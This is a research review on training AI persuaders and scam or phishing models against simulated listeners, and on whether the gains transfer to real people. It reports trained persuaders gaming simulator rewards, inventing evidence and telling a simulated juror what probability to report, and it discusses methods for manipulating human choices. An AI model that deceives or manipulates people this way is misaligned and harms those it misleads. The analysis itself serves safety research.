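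Doubling the weight on the belief reward, from 0.5 to 1, produced a small case of Goodhart's law inside the simulator. The best model from that run raised the listener's final belief to 0.67, as the main model did, but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios. With more training, acceptance fell to 17.5% on the test scenarios while it kept rising on the training scenarios.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues labelled the tactics in 5,108 of the persuaders' messages. Of the thirteen tactics, spelling out who would do what and when was most strongly associated with acceptance, but it ranked last for association with the belief reward. Asking about the listener's concerns ranked first for the belief reward but had no significant association with acceptance. Overall, the two rankings were uncorrelated.

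Here the same model, playing the same character, produced both the probes and the decisions, but the tactics that improved one didn't reliably improve the other. There is little reason to expect the probes to track real people's decisions any better.

### New listeners with the same instructions

Liu and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test on 60 of the scenarios, using two listeners the persuader had not encountered before, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures are rates of full acceptance.

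| Persuader | Qwen3-14B listening (used in training) | GPT-5.6 Luna listening | Claude Haiku 4.5 listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO | 51.7% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 21.7% | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 23.3% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 18.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |

PROBE-RPO beats every prompted model with all three listeners. If it had learned only the peculiarities of Qwen3-14B, its lead should have disappeared with the other two, so this result rules out the simplest form of overfitting.

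But the test left out the most useful baseline, untrained Qwen3-4B, so we can't tell how much of the 75% or the 45% came from training. It also left out the versions trained without the belief reward, so it can't show whether that reward helps with new listeners. With Claude Haiku 4.5 listening, the trained model leads GPT-5.6 Luna by ten scenarios out of 60, and the two tie at 76.7% if conditional acceptances also count.

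A quirk can come from the underlying model, the role or the scorer, and this test changed only the underlying model. The new listeners had the same kind of profiles and the same rules for deciding. A persuader that had learned to satisfy those rules would do well with any model that follows them, and might do best with the one that follows them most faithfully. That could be why GPT-5.6 Luna accepted PROBE-RPO's proposals more often than Qwen3-14B did. Luna isn't simply easier to persuade, since prompted Qwen3-14B did worse as a persuader with it. Liu and colleagues take the 75% as evidence that the persuader isn't limited to patterns specific to its training partner. Both explanations fit the numbers, and rewriting the rules while keeping the profiles would help distinguish them.

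The results by type of resistance raise a different doubt, because they varied with the model playing the listener. When the profile described a threat to the listener's identity, PROBE-RPO won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B in 65% of scenarios, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 80% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. With ambivalent profiles, the figures were 12.5%, 62.5% and 50%. These percentages are imprecise because they come from about twenty identity-threat scenarios and eight ambivalent ones. But all three models received the same written profiles, and if those profiles really captured how an ambivalent person behaves, the choice of model shouldn't matter this much.

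Liu and colleagues used no human participants and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, so it is unknown how much the training improves the model's ability to persuade people. They say the simulator is meant for controlled training and do not claim that it matches human behaviour. They mention testing whether people perceive the trained persuader as more competent, but measuring whether it changes people's decisions would be a stronger test, because people can find a persuader competent without being persuaded.

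### What a persuader could exploit

The simulated listener's rules tell it to state each concern plainly and to accept once every concern is resolved, so a persuader will do well by asking what the concerns are and answering them one by one. Real people often volunteer what they care about, as Moore and colleagues found, so part of this skill should carry over. But a person can also keep the decisive objection private, or still say no after every objection is answered, and the rules leave hardly any room for either.

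All three probes are worded so that yes favours the persuader. A constant bias towards yes would cancel out, because the reward depends on changes. In practice, belief started close to its minimum, at −0.96 on average. A message would be a problem if it made the model more agreeable without making the character more persuaded, as an elaborate show of understanding might. None of the probes measures whether the listener feels pressured or suspicious, although Liu and colleagues suggest adding one about pressure. It is also odd to reward the persuader for being rated persuasive, because a listener could answer as a critic of technique, and a real person who notices the technique may trust the persuader less.

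The decision, the probes and the strategy grade all come from copies of Qwen3-14B. If that model responds too favorably to, say, confident talk about next steps, the same error can enter the reward three times. Liu and colleagues looked for gaming by checking whether the goal reward and the judge's grade rose together during training. The two rose together except in the run with the doubled belief weight. This check could catch a persuader that forces a yes by means the judge grades poorly, but not a message that both the simulated listener and the judge wrongly favor. Using a different model as judge would make the check stronger.

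The listener also can't look anything up. Its rules let it insist on a document or a third party's confirmation, but it decides when to do so. A made-up figure that it doesn't question can settle a concern just as well as a true one.

### Lying to a juror who believes everything

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured how often trained persuaders make things up. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that matches nothing on the list counts as fabricated. The listener, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror and states the probability that the defendant is guilty after each of three rounds. The reward is

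$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for using the right output format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1.

Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 0.49 on average, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37. After 100 steps of GRPO, both raised it by 0.86, leaving the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues also tracked eleven tactics that they class as misaligned. These tactics distort the facts or coerce the listener, for example by telling the juror what probability to report. The number of different tactics used per trial rose by more than 25%. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or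 a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

Their auditor was another language model, so they had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 trials. The students agreed with it 95% of the time (κ = 0.81). They could see the verdicts while reviewing, which tends to raise agreement, but the growth in fabrication is far too large for auditing errors to explain.

Some of the fabrication looks more like confusion than deceit. When asked whether their own invented claims were true, the models made more mistakes as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked outside it.

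Using dishonest methods is a different problem from using methods that work only on the simulator. An invented eyewitness, for example, is dishonest but could convince real jurors too. Repeating a listener's own vocabulary is harmless, but it may work only on models. The distinction matters even more for a phishing attacker. Deception is its task, so counting its lies would not show whether it had overfitted to the simulator.

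The two problems probably overlap in this experiment. The juror's instructions state that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. They also tell the stubborn juror to discount weak or circumstantial points and to shift its position only for specific, well-supported proof. A prosecutor with a weak case can meet that demand by inventing specific proof, which the juror has been told to believe. The stubborn juror's role therefore rewards fabrication, which may be why the models fabricated more against it than against the neutral juror.

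In one published example, the trained Qwen3-4B told the simulated juror about surveillance video from a pub in a trial held no later than 1913, an anachronism that a person would presumably notice. Telling the juror what probability to report may also exploit a quirk of the simulator, since the juror has to produce a number and the prosecutor has just supplied one. Fabrication and this kind of coercion were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief, although honest logical argument was associated with a larger shift too.

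Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt, or first training on clean examples, helped initially, but the effect wore off during reinforcement learning. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at spotting such claims but barely changed their behaviour. Only a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned tactic had a lasting effect. After 200 steps, it cut the number of such tactics by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. Training the models on clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini before applying the penalty raised those reductions to 72% and 61%.

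The penalty made training less effective at moving the juror. Without it, training increased the shift in belief by 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. With it, the increases were only 27% and 26%, or 31% and 49% when the clean examples were also used, though the starting points differed slightly. If part of the unpenalised gain came from evidence that only this juror would believe, the penalty would reduce persuasiveness less with people than it did with the juror.

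All the jurors were language models, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real people may respond differently. They repeated the comparison of remedies with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror and found a similar pattern. It would be more informative to tell the juror that the prosecutor may be lying and see which invented claims still work.

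## Do gains made with simulated users carry over to real ones?

None of the researchers who tuned the phishing strategies and persuaders described so far tested them on human targets. Researchers who build helpful software, however, have trained booking systems and AI assistants on simulated users and then let real people use them.

This evidence is indirect because users want the assistant to succeed, while victims lose if the attacker succeeds, so the gap between simulator and people could be larger or smaller for attacks. But assistants and persuaders are trained in the same way, often with the same kind of simulated person, a general-purpose chatbot instructed to play a role. If this training fails to make an assistant more helpful to real users, one should at least doubt that it teaches an attacker model to deceive real people.

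### Testing on an unfamiliar simulator

A researcher who can't test a trained system on people can run a cross-simulator test, which pairs the system with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) credit Schatzmann and colleagues with proposing this test in 2005, because tests on people were expensive.

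Shi and colleagues ran the test on a system that finds and books restaurants. They built six user simulators. Three followed handwritten rules to decide what to do next, and three learned this from recorded conversations. To word their messages, some simulators filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that people had written, and some generated new ones. Shi and colleagues trained one system on each simulator by reinforcement learning, then ran every system with every simulator 200 times. They also had 100 crowdworkers use each system and say whether it had solved their problem, and an answer of "partially" counted as half.

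The table averages their success rates over the simulators that a system had not trained on.

| Simulator used in training | Same simulator | Other rule-based simulators | Other learned simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 98% | 63% | 89% | 81% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95% | 79% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, templates | 99% | 30% | 91% | 78% |
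| Learned, retrieved sentences | 94% | 28% | 84% | 82% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 77% | 21% | 68% | 61% |

A system's success with its own simulator barely predicts its success with people (rank correlation −0.09). Its average success with the other five simulators is a much better predictor (0.83), although with only six systems even that correlation just misses statistical significance. The system that did best with people had the second-lowest score with its own simulator. Shi and colleagues think that simulator's varied language made training harder but prepared the system for the many ways people phrase requests.

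The cross-simulator test was better at ranking the systems than at predicting how well they would do with people. Two of the systems trained on learned simulators succeeded less than a third of the time with rule-based simulators but solved about 80% of people's problems. Shi and colleagues trace these systems' weakness to moves that the learned simulators rarely made, such as asking for another option. The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for that move, so they presumably exposed the weakness more often than people did. The test's averages therefore depend on which simulators it includes.

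How realistic a simulator looks is also a poor guide to how well a system trained on it will work with people. Ten volunteers read conversations between the simulators and a separate rule-based system, and gave the highest overall rating to the learned simulator with templates. The system trained on that simulator performed second-worst with people, which is another reason not to judge simulated scams by how realistic experts find them.

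Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer simulators. In *ConvLab-3* (2022), a booking system trained on a rule-based simulator succeeded 93% of the time with that simulator, but only 71% and 56% of the time with two learned ones. A system trained on one of the learned simulators did slightly worse with the rule-based simulator (89%) but better with the two learned ones (86% and 63%). Zhu and colleagues also describe how a booking system could exploit a simulator by packing many pieces of information into one message. A simulated user will process them all, while a person would feel overloaded.

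### An experiment that changed only the simulator

The most informative test so far compares the same assistant before and after training, on both simulators and people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) started every training run from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They changed only the user simulator between runs, keeping the judges, scoring instructions and training method the same.

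All the main simulators used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The simplest, a role-player, received a goal (such as getting a text rewritten) and instructions to act like a human user. A second opened each conversation with a real user's message and role-played the rest. A third did the same but also drew a persona at random, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos.

The fourth was a simulator that Suh and colleagues trained to reproduce the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT models. It also started from real opening messages.

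In training, the assistant talked with its simulator for up to five exchanges, and two judge models scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The judges could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. Each run lasted about 300 steps and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant sent at least five messages, and each message went to two unnamed assistants. The participant saw both replies side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, and ties counted as half a win.

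After three days of training on eight processors with the simplest role-player, the assistant showed no improvement that people could detect, winning 50.6% of the time against the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The same amount of training with a simulator fitted to people's messages produced a modest but clear improvement. That assistant won 58.1% of the time against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained on the role-player.

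The study covers only three kinds of writing task, and these may favour the human-fitted simulator. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Three new judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the human-fitted simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-played simulator. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding.

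The comparison also changes both the opening messages and the later replies. The simplest role-player writes its own opening message, while the human-fitted simulator uses a real one. People did not test the assistants trained on the two intermediate simulators, so we can't tell from their choices how much of the benefit came from the openings and how much from more realistic later replies.

### When a new simulator misses the failure

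Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test, with judge scores rescaled to 0–100. It included a second human-fitted simulator, built from later conversations with newer ChatGPT models and never used in training.

| Assistant | Score with role-player | Score with human-fitted simulator | Score with second human-fitted simulator | Wins over untrained, WildBench | Wins over untrained, people |
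|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Trained on role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained on role-player with real openings | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Trained on role-player with real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Trained on human-fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

When tested with the role-player, all four trained assistants score between 87.6 and 88.7, above the untrained one, so the scores show that training helped but barely distinguish the four. The human-fitted simulators separate them more clearly, and they rank the two assistants that people also tested in the same order as the human test. Suh and colleagues conclude that a cross-simulator test can be a practical substitute for a human one.

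That is reasonable for choosing between assistants, but the test would have misled anyone asking whether a particular assistant had improved. The assistant trained on the role-player gained 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with each of two human-fitted simulators. From these numbers alone, a researcher would conclude that more than half of the improvement had carried over, but people showed no preference for the trained assistant.

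The most likely cause is the scorer. The test used a different simulated user but the same two judges as training. If the assistant had learned to write replies that those judges overrate, its score would rise with any user. Participants' comments loosely fit this explanation. They liked the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts and clean structure, but often found its replies stiff, with too many bullet points.

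The gain was more modest on WildBench, which used real users' messages and different judges. Training on the role-player raised the share of requirements met from 51.1% to 53.6%.

Other explanations are possible. The simulated conversations covered many subjects, while the participants only did writing tasks, so some of the 12 points may reflect improvements they had no chance to notice. Points on a judge's scale also don't convert into win rates, and a true win rate of 54% would be consistent with the human data. But the assistant trained on the human-fitted simulator gained 22 points, and participants preferred it on the same writing tasks, so these tasks can reveal an improvement.

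A cross-simulator test therefore needs both a new simulator and a new scorer. Liu and colleagues tested PROBE-RPO with unseen listeners, but they changed only the underlying model and kept the rules by which listeners decided, which leaves a similar gap. New judge models help only if their preferences differ from those of the old ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, four unfamiliar judge models gave much higher scores, but people barely noticed an improvement.

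### Exploitation or lack of practice?

Training on a simulator can fail to help real users for two reasons. The assistant may have exploited a quirk of the simulator, in which case its high score never reflected a useful skill. Or it may have learned a skill that is useful only with the kind of user it was trained on. For example, an assistant trained only with clear, patient users could respond very well to them but badly to vague ones.

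Only the first of these is overfitting to the simulator's quirks, and the difference affects how much more training an attacker model would need to work on real people. A model that has never met a victim who wants to ring a relative before paying may fail with such people only because it hasn't practised, and a few more realistic training conversations could make it dangerous. If its score came from flattering a simulator that believes any compliment, it would have to learn almost from scratch.

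Suh and colleagues favour the second explanation, saying that the role-player's unrealistic behaviour confines training to a small part of the conversations people have. Their comparison of the assistant trained on the human-fitted simulator with the one trained on the role-player with real openings supports this. When both talked to the role-player, the difference between them stayed about the same regardless of conversation length. With the human-fitted simulator, which withholds information and can be ambiguous, both did worse in longer conversations, but the role-play-trained assistant declined faster. Its small mistakes may lead to situations it has never practised, where it makes larger ones.

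The human study gives less support to the idea that awkward follow-up messages were the problem. If they were the whole problem, the role-play-trained assistant should have beaten the untrained one at the first message, before any follow-up, but its win rate stayed around 50% at every turn. However, the role-player also wrote its own openings in training, so even a person's first message may have been unfamiliar to the assistant. A human test of the assistant trained with real openings would help show whether this mattered.

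Suh and colleagues could test this more directly by showing people existing conversations between the role-player and the trained and untrained assistants, without saying which assistant is which. If readers agreed with the judges that the trained assistant was much better, its improvement with the role-player would be real but wouldn't have carried over to real users. If readers saw little difference, the judges would be the problem. The test would be imperfect because readers aren't users, but it would separate errors in the scoring from errors in the simulated user's behaviour.

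It would also help to sort the conversations with real people by how closely each person behaved like the role-player. If the trained assistant lacks practice with people unlike the role-player, it should do better with the clear, cooperative people and lose its advantage with the rest. If it learned to exploit the scorer, it should have no advantage with either group.

Both problems can occur in the same assistant. Shi and colleagues' learned simulators are a fairly clear case of missing practice, because the researchers identified a specific move that the systems had rarely encountered. The overloaded messages that Zhu and colleagues warn about would be exploitation.

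### Would more varied simulators help?

If a single simulator is too narrow, developers can train the attack model on many. Engineers who train robots in simulation vary the friction and the appearance of objects, so that the robot can't rely on any one setting and the real world looks like one more variation. Similarly, an attack model trained on simulated victims with different underlying models, profiles and rules would find it harder to rely on the quirks of one.

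Suh and colleagues' results give this limited support. On WildBench, real opening messages raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding random personas raised it to 61.3%. But in a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Personas did add about two points with each of the human-fitted simulators. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from the real messages.

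*Not Every User Says It All*, an October 2026 paper by Bao, Zhang and colleagues, is a stricter test of one kind of variation. Its simulated customers know what they want and explain it clearly, but a program removes parts of their replies before the agent receives them. Each sentence has a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech, and the customer doesn't know that anything is missing. Bao and colleagues call customers whose replies arrive complete "strong" and the others "weak". They trained agents on strong customers, weak customers, a mixture of both, and a curriculum that started with strong customers and gradually made them weaker.

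The table shows how often Qwen3.5-4B, the larger of the two agents, completed its task with the weakest users. The tasks come from the retail part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Users in training | Retail tasks | Booking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Strong | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| Weak, 20% of sentences lost | 40.2% | 77.1% |
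| Weak, 40% of sentences lost | 39.2% | 74.8% |
| Mixture | 43.1% | 77.8% |
| Curriculum | 42.2% | 75.4% |

Training on strong users helped with weak ones, and no other training method did reliably better. The mixture's lead of two or three points could easily be chance, since three runs of the same set-up on the booking tasks differed by as much as 6.1 points. The other methods were not reliably better for the smaller agent either, and on the booking tasks the mixture and the curriculum lowered its score with strong users by about ten points.

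Exposure to difficult users alone wasn't enough, because the agents had trouble identifying which missing detail mattered. Telling an agent to ask for repetition made it ask five times as often after a lost sentence but hardly changed its success rate. Ordinary GRPO may be part of the problem, because it gives a message that asks for a missing date the same credit as one that repeats a failed search in the same conversation.

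Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. STAGPO then compares messages from different conversations that had reached the same situation. The smaller agent, when trained on weak users, completed 76.8% of the booking tasks with weak users under STAGPO and 72.0% under ordinary GRPO.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the method itself, although Bao and colleagues describe it as making weak-user training useful. When they trained the smaller agent on strong users only, STAGPO raised its success with weak users from 63.7% to 72.9%. Switching to weak users in training added 3.9 points. For the larger agent, the method added 6.2 points and the weak users added 0.7. The method's gain here includes the effect of a short warm-up on the agent's own successful conversations.

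This is decent evidence that adding harder simulated users doesn't automatically make a model better at dealing with them. It is weaker evidence about simulator quirks, because losing sentences takes away information the agent needs, whereas varying a simulated victim's rules could remove an exploitable response without hiding anything. All the users in Bao and colleagues' experiments were also simulated, so it's unknown how the agents would do with real people who leave things out.

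Using varied simulators also can't remove an error they all share, and the models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than with people. Ten personas played by one model may behave too much alike to stand in for ten different victims.

### Fitting the simulator to people

Training the simulator on human data has produced the best result so far. In Suh and colleagues' study, it was the only approach that produced an assistant people could tell apart from the untrained one. Larger human-trained simulators also gave better results. On WildBench, assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. Role-playing simulators did not show the same improvement. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer model of the same size changed the win rate from 61.3% to 60.0%, and a newer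 32-billion-parameter one reached 63.3%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

A more capable chatbot writes more fluently and follows instructions better, but real users are often neither fluent nor consistent. The next generation of chatbots may therefore not be enough to make simulated victims realistic, though a larger model trained on real users' messages can capture more of what those users do.

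In earlier work on dialogue systems, training on simulators learned from data hasn't always produced better systems than training on rule-based ones. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the three systems trained on learned simulators did worse with people, on average, than those trained on rule-based simulators. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Their restaurant system did better when trained on a learned simulator than on a rule-based one, both in tests across simulators and with real users.

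The difference may come from the range of user behaviour each simulator covered. Shi and colleagues' learned simulators kept to the most common paths through a conversation, while Kreyssig and colleagues designed theirs to produce varied sentences and to change its request when no restaurant matched. A simulator can imitate typical behaviour well and still leave out the rarer responses that a system needs in training.

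The human data may also matter more than the simulation. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant, this time without a simulator. It read real conversations up to some point, wrote the next reply and received a score for that reply alone. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained on the human-fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of the time, and beat every assistant trained on role-players. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this assistant because the test has the same format as its training. With simulated users, who respond to what the assistant writes, it came second to the assistant trained on the human-fitted simulator. It was not tested with real users.

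Simulated victims would need to be trained on records of people responding to scams, which are much harder to collect and share than the hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations that WildChat users volunteered. Many of these records would show only the final loss or only the attacker's side. WildChat is a poor substitute because people asking a chatbot for help have little reason to suspect it. Suh and colleagues doubt that their simulator would work even for customer service, and in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the simulators trained to imitate users had trouble following complicated instructions.

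### Retraining the simulator as the model changes

A simulator that starts out accurate may not stay accurate. Suh and colleagues fitted theirs to people's replies to older ChatGPT models. As training changes the assistant, it writes messages unlike any in those records, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would react. They warn that the assistant could learn to exploit the resulting errors. A strongly optimised attack model could do the same, since its most heavily tuned messages would probably be the least like the data.

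One way to limit the damage is to start training from the middle of a real conversation and have the simulator write only the next reply or two, so that its errors have little time to build up. Suh and colleagues already use the real opening message and suggest extending this to later turns. But the assistant then can't learn strategies that work only after several exchanges. That would be a serious limitation for scams, because many scammers spend days or weeks building trust before asking for money.

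The other way is to retrain the simulator on people's responses to the latest version of the model. This directly supplies the missing data, and occasional rounds might be affordable. Suh and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. Repeated retraining of reward models, described earlier, reduced overoptimisation, but only up to a point.

Retraining without new human data is much less promising. Some dialogue researchers have trained the simulator and the system together, but Shi and colleagues note that the two may learn to exploit the task instead of solving it. When two models adapt only to each other, nothing keeps their language close to how people talk.

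Developers can collect new data for an assistant from people who want to use it. To retrain an attack model on real people, researchers would have to send its newest and most heavily tuned attacks to more people each round, with the same expense and ethical problems that led them to simulate victims.

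## When do methods tuned on a model of people work on people?

In most experiments so far, either the gains against a simulator shrank or nearly vanished when people replaced it, or nobody tested the method on people. But two groups of researchers have tuned a method of influence on a model of human responses and then found that it worked on people. Neither group used a prompted chatbot as the model, which probably explains much of their success.

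### Training a program to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, wanted a general way to find weaknesses in how people learn and choose. A program that learned by experimenting on people would need far too many of them, so the researchers used a substitute and proceeded in three steps:

1. They took records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions and fitted a small recurrent neural network to them. For the first task, they used data that other researchers had already published, and for the other two they collected their own. The network keeps an internal state, updates it after every trial, and predicts the person's next choice.
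2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls part of the task, such as which choices pay off, and earns reward when the network behaves as the adversary's goal requires.
3. They put the adversary in charge of the task and recruited new people. In two of the three tasks, the network runs in the background, takes in each person's real choices, and passes its internal state to the adversary as a summary of what that person has learned.

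The fitted network is effectively a simulated victim, although it picks buttons instead of writing replies.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. It learned to reward the target early and to assign the other square's rewards when the person was about to pick the target, which used up those rewards without the person seeing them.

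The second task had 350 trials. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape (90% of trials) and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary tried to cause mistakes by choosing only the order of the shapes, without any information about how people were responding. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and sent some to an adversary playing the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned as much as it liked. One adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to equalise the two players' earnings. The first made large repayments early, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

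| Task | People used to fit the network | New people tested | Comparison | Result on the network | Result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 50% target choices | 76.4% | 70% |
| Common and rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 9.5 errors with a random order | not given | 11.7 errors |
| Trust game, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | Random repayments | Slightly better than on people | Earned more than the random trustee |
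| Trust game, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Random repayments | Slightly better than on people | Smaller gap than with the random trustee |

All the differences from the comparison were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the first task, the gain was 26.4 percentage points with the simulator and 20 with people, so about three quarters of it carried over.

The other two tasks are weaker evidence. Dezfouli and colleagues collected the random-order and random-repayment data first and recruited the adversaries' opponents later, so they didn't randomly assign people to conditions. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors in the second task, which could hide some of the adversary's effect if it pushed people over that limit. In the trust game, a random trustee gives back half of what it receives on average, so another trustee could earn more just by keeping more. A human trustee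 who repaid generously at first and then stopped might have done as well as the adversary.

### Why it didn't overfit more

For the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 training configurations and evaluated each at nine points between 100,000 and 900,000 iterations. They ran each of the resulting 162 versions against the network 2,000 times and kept the best. If the network had contained many exploitable quirks, selecting among this many versions should have turned up some.

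The adversary had few ways to exploit quirks in the network, because it had only four options on each trial: reward both squares, neither, or either one alone. It could arrange these in unusual sequences, but it couldn't show the network a new kind of event. The networks were also very small, with ten units for the first task, eight for the second and three for the trust game. Dezfouli and colleagues kept them small because an adversary can push a network into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions may be poor. If this happens, they suggest refitting the network to people's responses to the adversary, which they did not need to do here. They conjecture that repeating this process will often converge.

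They suggest that the 6.4-point shortfall in the first task may be due to differences between the people used to fit the network and those who faced the adversary, but mild overfitting would look the same. Since they tested only the winning version on people, we don't know whether a version with less training would have done as well.

Fitting the network to people mattered, though. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula in which a learner keeps an estimate of each option's value and adjusts it after every outcome. This adversary got a network fitted to Q-learners to choose the target 73.8% of the time, and the Q-learners themselves 73.4%. With the network fitted to people, their supplementary information reports only 58.1%. The adversary's gain over 50% fell from 23.8 points to 8.1, a loss of about two thirds. The adversary tuned on the human network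 did even worse with Q-learning, at 55.2%.

This test was across simulators, not on people, but the task, the training method and the limit of 25 rewards per square stayed the same. It is good evidence that even in a task this simple, the model of people has to resemble people in the relevant respect.

### What the adversary exploits

A network's preferences may settle at a steady level if conditions stay the same, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call this resting point an attractor. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted even smaller networks, with four units, to a two-option choice task and a go/no-go task like the one with the shapes. They then compared the networks' attractors with and without an adversary.

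In the choice task, the level at which preferences settled without reward rose from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log-odds, as the units in the abstract suggest, the chance of picking the option in question rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the pattern behaviour returns to, rather than influencing each trial separately. If they are right, this helps to explain why the attacks carried over, because even a crude network can learn a slow-changing habit from people, and new people will share it.

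In the go/no-go task, the attractor for the "no-go" signal moved from −2.81 to +1.32, while Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary caused two extra errors. A large shift in the attractor can accompany a small change in behaviour because an attractor describes where behaviour would end up if conditions never changed, and in these tasks they change constantly.

George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted, and that a person's baseline attractor predicts how susceptible they are (r = −0.60). If susceptibility is the change from the baseline, though, a noisy baseline produces a negative correlation by itself, because someone who scores unusually low by chance will tend to score higher next time, even without an adversary.

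### Choosing political arguments by their predicted effect

A persuader who uses language can vary far more than one who only sets the payoffs of two squares. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tuning can still work in conversation. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's effect is the difference in final opinion between the people it tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

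For one kind of tuning, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o. They fitted it to the people's changes of opinion, so that it could predict from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the person's opinion. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-n selection).

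With two Llama models, selection added 2.32 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points on average to a baseline of 9.8. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies resemble one another more than Llama's do, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If the problem were instead that the reward model judges unfamiliar text badly, it should have done worse with Llama, because it was trained on conversations with GPT-4o.

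In this system, a real person rather than a simulated listener answered every message, so the reward model only had to predict the effect of the next reply, and its errors couldn't build up over a simulated conversation. The candidate replies were also ones the persuader might have sent anyway, which kept the search close to ordinary text.

Choosing the best of 12 is mild selection for one reply, but conversations averaged seven turns. If we add up the KL divergence over seven such choices, the distance comes to about 3.3, slightly more than for a single choice among 60,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues warned against comparing different methods this way, so the figure shows only that the total selection pressure wasn't trivial.

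With selection, the Llama models also made 1.15 more checkable factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. Across the different prompts in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model had presumably learned to favor something besides more factual claims.

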